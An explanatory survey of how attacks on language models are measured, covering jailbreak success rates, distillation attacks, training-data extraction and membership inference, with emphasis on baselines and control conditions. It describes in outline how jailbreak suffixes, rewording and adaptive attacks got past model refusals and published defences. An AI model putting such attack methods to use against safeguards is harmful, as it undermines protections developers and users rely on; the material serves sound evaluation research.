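# Baselines and control conditions for measuring attacks on language models

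## What an attack's gain is, and what it can be compared with

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. They also try to keep a model's training text private and, if the model is commercial, to stop competitors from copying it. An attack is an attempt to defeat one of these protections, and researchers run attacks to test how well the protections hold. They usually report the result as a number. For example, an attack might get answers to 65% of forbidden requests, or raise a copied model's exam score by a third.

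A reader can learn very little from a number like that on its own. If the model already answered 60% of the requests when someone simply asked, the attack hardly did anything. The number has to be compared with a baseline, and the same attack can have a large or small measured effect depending on which baseline is chosen.

### The kinds of attack

The best-known kind of attack is the jailbreak. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines it as an attack through the prompt that aims to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. In a successful jailbreak, a model that refuses a plain request answers the same request when it is reworded or wrapped in other text.

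A membership-inference attack targets the training data instead. The attacker has some text, such as a medical record, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Fine-tuning circumvention (also NIST's term) requires more access, because the attacker must be able to change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The attacker trains the model a little further until it stops refusing.

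Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, separates authorized from adversarial uses. The distinction matters because, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes, laboratories routinely and legitimately use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In the same post, Anthropic accused three other laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if the accusation is accurate, the 16 million figure measures only how much was taken. Measuring how much the student models improved requires a comparison.

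### Gain, controls and baselines

The attack gain is the score with the attack minus the score in a comparison condition. The gain can't be interpreted unless that condition is stated.

For jailbreaks, the score is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack succeeds. A judge decides what counts as success. The judge can be a person, a rule such as a search for certain phrases, or another language model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the judge as a function that takes a request and the model's response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the simplest case, the ASR is the average of these values. They also find the name misleading, because the rate counts goals the attacker reached, not attempts that worked. An attacker with hundreds of tries per request can therefore get a higher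 rate than one with a single try, even if its method is no better.

The obvious comparison condition is the same request without the attack, which can succeed on its own. In an evaluation that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, Chu and colleagues sent 160 supposedly forbidden requests to chat models exactly as written. The success rates ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, both models from 2023. The rates were this high partly because many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. An attack with an ASR of 0.60 on that set would have a gain of 0.29 on Llama 2 and 0.08 on Vicuna.

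MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, does the same subtraction from the defender's side. Its draft jailbreak benchmark (version 0.5) subtracts the share of acceptable responses under attack from the share under normal conditions and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 percentage points. Of the 39 text models in the draft, 35 got lower grades under attack. MLCommons rightly uses the same automated judge for both conditions, since a change of judge could itself produce a gap, but this does not make the judge accurate. MLCommons puts the judge's error rates at 17.1% for false "safe" verdicts and 29.7% for false "unsafe" ones, which it considers too high for high-stakes decisions.

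Besides asking plainly, an attack can be compared with a control condition or a baseline, terms that researchers use loosely. A control condition is a run that matches the attack except for the one ingredient whose effect is in doubt. A baseline is a simpler or already available method that the attack must beat to be of interest. In a drug trial, a placebo is a control because it matches the drug in everything but the active substance, which isolates that substance's effect. The standard treatment is a baseline. It may differ from the new drug in many ways, but patients care about this comparison because the standard treatment is what they would otherwise get. A new drug may work better than the placebo and still work less well than the standard treatment.

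Chouldechova and colleagues also use a medical comparison. In their hypothetical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. In the matching red-teaming study, a new jailbreak has an ASR of 0.65 and an existing one 0.40. The claim that the new method is superior also applies to patients or requests outside the study, and the two rates can support it only if they estimate the same thing. Comparing two-year survival on one arm with three-year survival on the other would not meet that condition. They argue that jailbreak papers fairly often make the equivalent mistake, for example by comparing the best of several hundred responses with a single response.

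### Three meanings of "untrained"

Many attacks involve training something, so a natural comparison is with the untrained version. However, "untrained" has three largely unrelated meanings in this literature.

In work on fine-tuning and distillation, the "untrained" model is the student or target just before the attacker starts training it, though its developer has already trained it at length. Subtracting its score from the score after the attack measures the combined effect of what the new data taught, the extra training steps, any change in the length and format of answers, and any drop in refusals. A student that refused half the test questions before the attack and none after it will show a large gain even if it learned nothing.

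Some attacks are themselves trained models, and their untrained control is the same model before it was trained to attack. How well this control performs depends on the model. A small classifier with random weights can only guess, but a general-purpose language model may already write passable jailbreaks before it is trained to write them. In that case, the gain from training is only the improvement over what the model could already do.

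An older example from privacy research shows why this control is not enough. NIST describes a membership-inference method, due to Shokri and colleagues, in which the attacker trains thousands of "shadow models" that imitate the target, some with a given record in their training data and some without, and then trains a further model to tell the two cases apart. NIST also describes a rule by Yeom and colleagues that needs no trained attack model. It guesses that a record was in the training data if the target's loss on it, meaning its prediction error, is below the average for training examples. The first method needs far more computation, but NIST reports that the two have about the same precision when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms. The first method would surely beat an untrained version of itself by a wide margin, and that comparison alone would not reveal that a simple loss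 threshold does about as well.

The remaining meaning is a model that was not trained on the data in question, though it may have been fully trained on everything else. The omitted data may be a single record or a body of knowledge. Membership inference depends on this reference because a low prediction error on a text can mean either that the model trained on the text or that the text is easy to predict. Comparison with a model that was not trained on the text distinguishes these cases. The same reference is used in machine unlearning, where a developer tries to remove something a model has learned. NIST describes the exact method as retraining from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. Retraining without the unwanted records produces a model that did not learn from them. Other methods use less computation, adjusting the existing weights with the aim of producing a similar model.

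The sentence "the attack gains 20 points over an untrained model" could mean that fine-tuning improved a student, that practice improved an attacker, or that a target behaves differently on text it has seen. A reader who picks the wrong meaning will draw the wrong conclusion, even though the number is correct. Naming the model and the training it lacks prevents this and takes only half a line.

### A worked example with invented scores

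Suppose an attacker has a weak open model, whose weights anybody can download, and wants to improve it at some task by distilling a strong closed model, the target. A judge grades the answers from 0 to 10. The scores below are invented.

| Condition | Score | Gain over the weak model | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model before any distillation | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Weak model after self-distillation | 2.1 | 0.1 | 3% |
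| Weak model after distillation from a strong open model | 3.0 | 1.0 | 29% |
| Weak model after distillation from the closed target | 3.4 | 1.4 | 40% |
| The closed target itself | 5.5 | 3.5 | 100% |

The second row is a self-distillation control, which applies the attacker's whole training procedure to answers the weak model wrote itself. The third is an open-teacher control, which replaces the target with the strongest freely downloadable model.

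The last column is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained − weak) / (strong − weak)

For the student of the closed target, this gives (3.4 − 2.0) / (5.5 − 2.0) = 1.4 / 3.5 = 0.40, so an abstract could accurately say that the attack "recovers 40% of the gap". But the student of the open teacher recovers 1.0 / 3.5, or 29%, without using the target at all. Using the closed target instead of the open teacher therefore adds only 11 percentage points.

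Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced PGR at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, to study whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a stronger model. They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and measured how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's score and its own best, which they took to be its score after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 meant it closed the whole gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically closed about half the gap. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, applied the formula to an attack, setting zero at the student's score before fine-tuning. They added two comparison runs with similar amounts of data, one on the student's own outputs and one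 on public textbooks.

The formula is the same when applied to distillation attacks, but its meaning is different. "Recovered" fits the original use because the strong model plausibly had the ability all along. In a distillation attack, the top of the scale is a different model's performance, and the student may never have had the ability it is said to recover. "Share of the distance covered" would be a better name, though the old one is still in use.

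Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, does not change PGR, so a 10-point scale and a 100-point scale give the same result. But PGR is sensitive to its two end points, the weak and strong models' scores. If the closed target refused some of the test questions and so scored 4.0 instead of 5.5, the same student's PGR would rise from 40% to 70% without any improvement in the student. The top score should therefore come from a version of the target that does not refuse. If the weak and strong models score nearly the same, the denominator approaches zero and a trivial change in the student's score produces an enormous change in PGR. When the weak model outscores the strong one, PGR is invalid, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes. For these reasons, PGR should always be reported with the raw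 scores.

### What a comparison can answer

The weak model's own score of 2.0 is the right comparison for judging whether anything changed at all, but the judgment also requires some idea of the noise. If each score in the table has an independent standard error of 0.1, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.14. The gain of 1.4 is ten times that and clearly real, while the 0.1 from self-distillation could easily be chance.

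Controls test whether a particular ingredient caused the change. Self-distillation keeps the training procedure but replaces the teacher's answers with the student's own, and the score drops from 3.4 to 2.1. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from the teacher's answers rather than from additional training. This shows that the student needed a better teacher than itself, but not that it needed the closed model. The open-teacher run tests whether the closed model was necessary, and most of the gain remains when the open teacher replaces it.

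That run is also a baseline, since anybody can download the open model, and it helps show whether the attack beats an easy method. Even easier methods may exist, such as training the student on textbooks or writing a better prompt without any training. If an attack beats its controls but loses to a better prompt, it may be an interesting finding about training, but it gives little reason to worry about distillation.

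The most important comparison for policy is with the attacker's best alternative. The marginal gain is what an attacker obtains beyond the best alternative available without the target. In the table, this is 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.4 if the open teacher's student is the best alternative, but the table omits the open teacher itself. If that model scores 3.8 on the task, an attacker with the hardware to run it would do better using it than either student, and the marginal gain from attacking the closed model is zero.

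How much a marginal gain of 0.4 points matters depends on where it falls on the scale. If answers become usable at 3.3, the closed model made the difference between a student that fails and one that works, but if they become usable only at 5, neither student is useful to the attacker.

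## Before 2024: lessons from image classifiers and the first success rates on chat models

Researchers working on image classifiers learned to distrust measured success rates well before anyone attacked a chat model. A classifier assigns an image to a category, and an adversarial example is an image altered to make the classifier choose the wrong category. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. In a typical test, the attacker may change each pixel by at most about 3% of its full range, and the score is the classifier's accuracy on the altered images. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers proposed many defences, and others soon broke most of them.

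### How a defence can look stronger than it is

The standard attack on a classifier uses its gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times. A defence can make this attack fail by removing the adversarial examples or by spoiling the gradient so that the attack doesn't find the ones that are still there, and the accuracy figure looks the same in both cases.

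In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on making gradients less useful to attackers. Some contained steps with no usable gradient, and others added randomness that made the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next. Attacks designed around these problems defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

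One of the defences re-encoded the pixel values. Combined with adversarial training (training the classifier on adversarial examples), it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, which the new attack reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust. In the defence's original evaluation, an attack with full knowledge of the classifier's weights had reduced accuracy only to 80%, while images altered to fool a different classifier, without using those weights, had reduced it to 67%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the original results already indicated that the attack using the weights must have been broken.

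### The sanity checks

Athalye and colleagues listed several warning signs of this kind, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expanded them into a checklist. In most of the checks, the evaluator runs the attack under conditions where the correct result is known in advance, which requires no new ideas about the defence.

| Check | Expected result | What a failure reveals |
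|---|---|---|
| Try random noise of the permitted size | It succeeds less often than the attack | The attack misses adversarial examples that chance can find |
| Compare many small steps with one large step | Many steps do better | The search is getting stuck |
| Double the number of steps | The success rate stays the same | The search stopped too early |
| Allow larger changes to the image | The success rate never falls | The attack is flawed |
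| Remove the limit on changes | The attack reaches 100% success | Somebody is applying the attack incorrectly |
| Compare attacks with and without access to the weights | Access helps | The defence is probably spoiling the gradient |
| Attack a similar model without the defence | The attack succeeds | Something other than the defence is stopping the attack |

An attack with no limit on how much it changes the image has to succeed 100% of the time, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If only 90% of attempts succeed, the other 10% fail because of a fault in the attack, and the same fault probably affects the results under the normal limit.

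Random noise serves as a baseline for attacks on image classifiers, and Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random choices per image. If noise fails to fool the classifier, that is very weak evidence that the defence works. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker who searches for one deliberately may find it at once.

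Attacking a model without the defence is a positive control, a condition known to produce the effect. If an attack can't fool an undefended classifier, its failure against a defended one is not evidence that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing a new attack on defences that others have already broken, or on a model built to be insecure. For a defence that uses randomness, the evaluator can fix the random choices, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restore the randomness.

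All of these checks test the attack. If one fails, the measured robustness is unreliable, but passing them all doesn't show that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" because a useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not pass them all. They put more weight on the adaptive attack, in which the evaluator works out why existing attacks fail against a particular defence and designs a new attack to suit it.

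Researchers largely took this advice, but their evaluations were still too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences were tested against an adaptive attack in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which came with adaptive evaluations, and broke every one. In most cases they could reduce accuracy to that of a baseline model, so the defence had added nothing. One common fault in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Another was to make the attack too complicated, and the attacks Tramèr and colleagues used were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced.

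Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But they did not pick them by the result, and the finding is good evidence that the word "adaptive" in a paper guarantees little and that an evaluator can't adapt an attack by running a standard program.

### Weak attacks and weak baselines

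Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Somebody testing a defence should therefore give the attacker every advantage. For instance, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a defence as having failed on an image if any of the attacks fools the classifier.

A paper that proposes a new attack can make the opposite mistake of comparing it with a weak baseline, which makes the attack look strong just as a weak attack makes a defence look strong. If the new attack works, the target is vulnerable whatever the baseline. But the claim that the method is an advance, or that its special ingredient matters, depends entirely on the comparison. In both cases, researchers choose what their own work has to beat. They can get this wrong without being dishonest, simply by spending months tuning their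 own method and an afternoon on the other.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first widely transferable automated jailbreak. It uses a computer search to find text that, when added to the end of a forbidden request, makes a chat model answer it. The paper compared this method with three earlier search methods on 100 requests that the searches had not used. On Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, the new method succeeded on 98% of the requests and the earlier ones on 3%, 6% and 98%, so it gained 95 points over the weakest baseline and nothing over the strongest. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the new method succeeded on 84% and the best earlier one on 35%, a gain of 49 points.

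Zou and colleagues reported all three baselines and ran every method for the same number of steps, so readers can see that Vicuna was too easy a target to distinguish between the two best methods. Without the strongest baseline, the Vicuna result would have looked like the more impressive of the two results.

### How the 2023 studies scored success

It is easy to judge whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, because the label is either right or wrong. A chat model responds in free text, so an attack's score depends on the judge. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt at executing the behavior", and they allowed for human judgment about whether a response was a refusal.

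Because reading thousands of responses is slow, early jailbreak researchers often searched each response for listed refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counted any response without one as a success. This method takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same response, but it doesn't check whether the model answered the request. It therefore counts nonsense, and refusals worded differently from the listed phrases, as successes.

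When Zou and colleagues joined several of their attack texts into one, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. Their success rate fell from 29.1% to 24.2%. A request for clarification may contain no refusal phrase, so scoring by a list of refusal phrases might have shown a higher success rate instead. Researchers later measured how much such scoring misleads, and others examined whether the answers counted as successes were useful.

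The same study also tested the unchanged request, which is the most important comparison for a jailbreak. The scores below are success rates in percent on 388 requests, for commercial models from 2023.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with a simple instruction from earlier work | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
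| Request with one text found by the search | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Success with at least one of several such texts | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Sending the request unchanged controls for successes that the attack didn't cause, such as answers to harmless requests or to ones that the model's refusal training doesn't cover. The judge may also mistake certain refusals for answers. If it does so equally often with and without the attack, subtracting the success rate on unchanged requests removes the error. The correction here is at most 8 points, but it was far larger on the requests that Chu and colleagues used.

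The simple instruction in the next row is a baseline. Measured against it, the strongest condition gains 33.8 points on GPT-4 instead of 38.9. On Pythia-12B, an open model, the same instruction succeeded nearly every time without any search, so there was almost no room for the new attack to improve on it.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the search. The attack appends text to the request, so the nearest equivalent of random noise would be random text of the same length, which the comparison on the commercial models doesn't include. In the last row, the attacker also gets up to four attempts per request, while the unchanged request is tried once. This is reasonable for testing the models' defences, for the same reason that an image counts as lost if any attack works, but it favours the attack when measuring how good the method is. Repeating the unchanged request would have made little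 difference for the GPT and Claude models, because Zou and colleagues set them to give near-identical answers each time, but an attacker with four attempts could have reworded it.

Rewording may have been a strong baseline. When the attack failed against GPT-3.5, one author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request and got nearly all of them answered. But the reworded prompts already contained the attack's text, so this doesn't show how well rewording would have worked by itself.

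### When random prompts made a model look private

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested how much of its training text a model would reproduce. Because companies do not publish their training data, the researchers collected nine terabytes of public text for comparison. They counted a passage as memorised if it shared a run of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) with that collection.

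A rule like this needs its own control, because two texts can share a phrase by coincidence. Nasr and colleagues checked news articles written after the largest datasets were created and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. To be safe, they required matches twice that long. The resulting counts are, if anything, too low. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, while the automatic check had found only 70.

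Their baseline attack prompted each model with short random strings of tokens. This method had already extracted memorised text from many models not trained for conversation. On gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to a copied passage. The figure was 0.031% for OPT-1.3B, a small and lightly trained open model, and at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model without the conversational training. One could reasonably infer that alignment, the training that makes a model behave as a helpful assistant, had stopped the chat model from emitting its training data.

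Nasr and colleagues raise that inference and reject it. With a different kind of prompt, the same chat model emitted training data about 150 times as often as before, and three times as often as the base model, which showed that the text was still in its weights. They then took 1,000 of the longest passages they had recovered and gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, while the related instruct model completed 75%. Even this test, which used real training text that an outside attacker would not normally have, failed to reveal most of what the chat model was known to have memorised.

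The instruct model serves much the same purpose as the undefended classifier in the earlier checks. Random prompts drew memorised text out of it, which shows that the test could detect memorisation in a similar model. The low rate on the chat model could then mean that alignment had removed the text or only made it harder to reach. Random prompts couldn't distinguish these explanations, but a stronger attack did. This is also why Nasr and colleagues argue that auditors need access to the base model as well as the finished product.

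The 150-fold increase is relative to a weak baseline, so it is a good measure of how misleading the random prompts were. The threefold rate relative to the base model is more useful for judging how private the chat model was.

Developers of defences for language models also kept making the older mistake. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 recent defences and got past all of them, with success rates above 90% for most. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

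## 2023–2026: Privacy attacks beaten by methods that never looked at the model

Membership inference, a less ambitious attack than extraction, tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. An author might use it to find out whether a developer trained on their book without permission, and a researcher might use it to check whether test questions had leaked into the training data. In 2023 and 2024, researchers published several such attacks on large language models, with scores that looked good. Simple methods with no access to the model later scored even better on the same tests.

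### Why guessing should score 50%

To measure an attack, an evaluator collects texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). The attack scores each text, for example by how well the model predicts it, and labels texts above a threshold as members. Lowering the threshold catches more members but also mislabels more non-members.

Researchers usually summarize an attack's performance by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of members caught against the share of non-members flagged. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so a perfect attack gets 100% and random guessing gets 50%. Many researchers also report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate. For example, they set the threshold so that the attack flags only 1% of non-members, then report the share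 of members it catches. Random guessing would catch 1%. This measure suits privacy better because an attack that identifies a few people's records with near certainty does harm even if it fails on all the others.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as a game in which a fair coin decides whether the attacker receives a member (a text from the training data) or a non-member. If both kinds of text come from the same distribution, the text alone gives no clue to which kind it is, so any success above 50% must come from the model. This reasoning fails if the two kinds differ. For example, if every training text, and no other, began with the same odd sentence, anyone could get a near-perfect score by looking for that sentence, even if the model had retained nothing.

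An evaluator who trains a small model can avoid the problem by randomly splitting a dataset and training on one part. With a large language model, someone else has already done the training, often on undisclosed data, so researchers had to assemble sets of members and non-members afterwards.

### Three ways to guess without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets that researchers had built by taking members from sources the developers were known or thought to have trained on, and non-members from similar sources, often the same website at a later date. They built a blind baseline for each dataset, which is a method that attempts the attack's task without access to the target model, using three techniques across the datasets.

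Date detection extracts the dates mentioned in a text and predicts "member" if all of them fall before a cutoff. It works because people rarely mention specific future dates, though it misclassifies new texts that mention only old dates.

A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Das and colleagues trained one on 80% of the members and non-members, correctly labelled, and tested it on the other 20%. Testing on separate texts matters because the classifier could otherwise succeed by memorising its examples.

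The remaining technique finds the rare n-grams (here, runs of one to five words or characters) that are most over-represented among members, and predicts "member" for any new text that contains one. Most texts contain none, so it rarely predicts "member", but it is usually right when it does, as a low false-positive rate requires.

The table gives the results in percent. TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate.

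| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 on | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Articles from before March 2020 | Articles from after August 2023 | AUC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
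| Temporal arXiv | Research papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| LAION-MI | English image captions | Captions translated into English by machine | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5 | 8.9 |
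| Gutenberg | Old books added to Project Gutenberg before February 2019 | Old books added later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8 | 55.1 |

On WikiMIA, at a 5% false positive rate, date detection alone identified 52.3% of members and the bag-of-words classifier identified 94.7%. Both beat the best attack that used the model, which identified 43.2%.

The builders of some of these datasets tried hard to make the two groups alike. One team compared papers from adjacent months, but the March papers were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which came out that month, or to contain a term associated with a conference that had a deadline that month. The Gutenberg team used only books published between 1850 and 1910, but the website had at some point changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html", so the preface showed roughly when the book was added. In LAION-MI, 0.3% of the members' captions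 contained non-breaking spaces. None of the other captions did, because the translation program could not produce that character.

Some of these wins are less convincing than others, and three are by less than a percentage point. The Gutenberg baseline fell to 16.6%, slightly below the published attack, when Das and colleagues removed the formatting from the books' text. On BookMIA, the classifier could learn characters' names from some passages of a book and recognise them in others. When Das and colleagues put all of each author's books in either the training set or the test set, its AUC dropped to 80.3%, below the attack's 88.0%.

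A blind baseline can show that members and non-members differ even if it doesn't beat the attack. If the two groups were alike, it would score 50%, or 1% on the stricter measure, far below the observed 80.3% and 16.6%. Most of the baselines also learned from labelled members and non-members, which a real attacker would rarely have, so they are better understood as a test of the dataset than as rival attacks.

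### What the blind baselines refute

These evaluations did not demonstrate a leak. A model trained before 2023 tends to predict text about the events of 2023 badly, whether or not its developer trained it on any particular older text. An attack that measures prediction error will therefore separate old pages from new ones and appear to detect membership in the training data.

An attack that loses to a blind baseline may still be detecting a real leak from the model, but the dataset can't show it. BookMIA's members are books that GPT-3 was already known to have memorised, and Nasr and colleagues had extracted training text from ChatGPT word for word. Subtracting the blind score from the attack's score doesn't give the size of the leak either. On BookMIA, the attack beats the stricter classifier by 7.7 points, but that margin could come from the model or from clues in the text that a bag of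 words misses.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, had reached a similar suspicion through a different experiment. They attacked Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, using non-members from progressively later dates. The attacks' scores rose as the time gap between members and non-members grew. The models and their training data didn't change, so a stronger leak can't explain the rise. When the non-members came from the Pile itself, the attacks barely beat guessing.

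This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use membership inference in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*. Proof requires a low false-positive rate, which is hard to evaluate when the training data is secret, as Yin, Morris and colleagues note in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026). An author would need to know how often the attack flags books like theirs when the developer hasn't used them. Measuring this requires a set of comparable books that are certainly not in the training data, and the eight datasets show how easy it is to get such a set wrong.

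### Reference models that never saw the text

Blind baselines test whether the two groups of texts are alike. A reference model that did not train on the text shows how much of the target model's low error comes from the text being easy to predict. How well this works depends on how else the two models differ.

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) measured this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*. They divided collections of news summaries, tweets and Wikipedia excerpts into equal parts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on one part, used another as non-members, and set aside a further part for training reference models. The table shows the attack's AUC in percent with different references.

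| Reference model | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the target's own error only) | 64 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on similar text from elsewhere | 75–78 | 77–81 | not tested |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on other samples of the same collection | 94 | 89 | 90 |

GPT-2 before fine-tuning is an easy reference model to obtain, and it corrects for texts that any model would predict well. But unlike the target, it has not trained on these particular summaries or on news summaries in general. The second difference is large, since fine-tuning reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 56.8 to 30.0 on news summaries outside the training data (non-members). The target therefore predicts even non-members much better than the reference does, by amounts that vary from text to text, and this variation hides the smaller effect of having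 trained on a given text.

A reference model fine-tuned on other samples from the same collection has also learned the general style, so it differs systematically from the target only in which texts it was trained on. That makes it a strict control and explains most of the jump from 76% to 94%. It is also the reference model an attacker is least likely to have. If the target was trained on a hospital's records, an outsider can't get tens of thousands of other records from the same hospital. Reference models trained on text that merely resembled the training data did little better than the unmodified GPT-2, even though Mattern and colleagues picked each one by how well the attack did with it, which a real attacker could not do.

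Mattern and colleagues proposed comparing the target model's error on a text with its error on near-copies that differ by one word. This attack needs no reference model, and its AUC on news was 79%, slightly higher than that of attacks using realistic reference models. They also describe it as competitive with the ideal reference model, which is true only at the very lowest false-positive rates. On news at a 0.01% false-positive rate, it caught 0.29% of members, while the attack using the ideal reference model caught 0.16%.

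A reference model can also help an evaluator check an attack. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses one to sort texts into five bands of difficulty, and compares how far the target model's probabilities have shifted for members and non-members within each band. The average shift was 0.312 for members and 0.041 for non-members in the easiest band, and 0.279 and 0.005 in the hardest, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference. A gap in date or source between the two groups still could, because the sorting controls only for difficulty.

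### Strong attacks with thousands of reference models

Evaluators, unlike outside attackers, can randomly choose which texts a target model trains on, but they have to train the models themselves. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models from scratch, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web text. For any given text, some of the reference models had therefore trained on it and others had not, and the attack tested which group the target resembled. Because the members were chosen at random, a blind baseline could beat 50% only by luck.

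With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC ranged from 54.7% to 69.9%, depending on the size of the target. Each target had trained once on an amount of data suited to its size, as is common in practice. Training twice on the same data made targets more vulnerable. When Hayes and colleagues halved the dataset for a model with 44 million parameters and trained on it twice, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose from 62.0% to 74.4%.

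This is the best evidence that language models do leak membership from ordinary pretraining, and that earlier attacks failed partly because they were weak. But the leak is modest, and the largest of these models is far smaller than a commercial one. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable, so there is no obvious way to extrapolate the results. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how vulnerable a text was to membership inference and how easily they could extract it, so a poor score on one test is little help in predicting the result of the other.

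### Swapping the members and the non-members

When a random split isn't possible, an evaluator can run the experiment in both directions. Yin and colleagues did this for distillation, using two sets of worked solutions to the same problems, one written by DeepSeek-R1 and the other by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They trained one student model on DeepSeek's solutions and used Gemini's as non-members, then trained another student on Gemini's solutions and used DeepSeek's as non-members.

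Reversing the roles cancels out any fixed preference for one style of writing. If a rule that favours DeepSeek's style has an AUC of 90% in the first direction, it will have an AUC of 10% in the second, because the same texts are now the wrong answer. Its average is therefore 50%.

Yin and colleagues' attack trains the target further and rewards it for reconstructing the candidate texts, on the theory that members are easier to reconstruct. Its AUC was 98.4% for the student of DeepSeek and 85.2% for the student of Gemini, an average of 91.8%. (The paper's text gives 97.0% and 86.9%, with almost the same average.) An attack that used only prediction error averaged 62.5%. A fixed preference for one teacher's style can't produce these results, so the attack must be using something the student acquired in training.

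However, the student may have picked up DeepSeek's style rather than the individual texts. All the non-members came from a teacher that the student had not learned from, so the attack could succeed by recognising that style. A student trained on different DeepSeek solutions might give the same result. To test whether the student was trained on particular solutions, the non-members would have to be unused solutions from the same teacher. Recognising the teacher may be enough for a company that only wants to know whether someone distilled its model.

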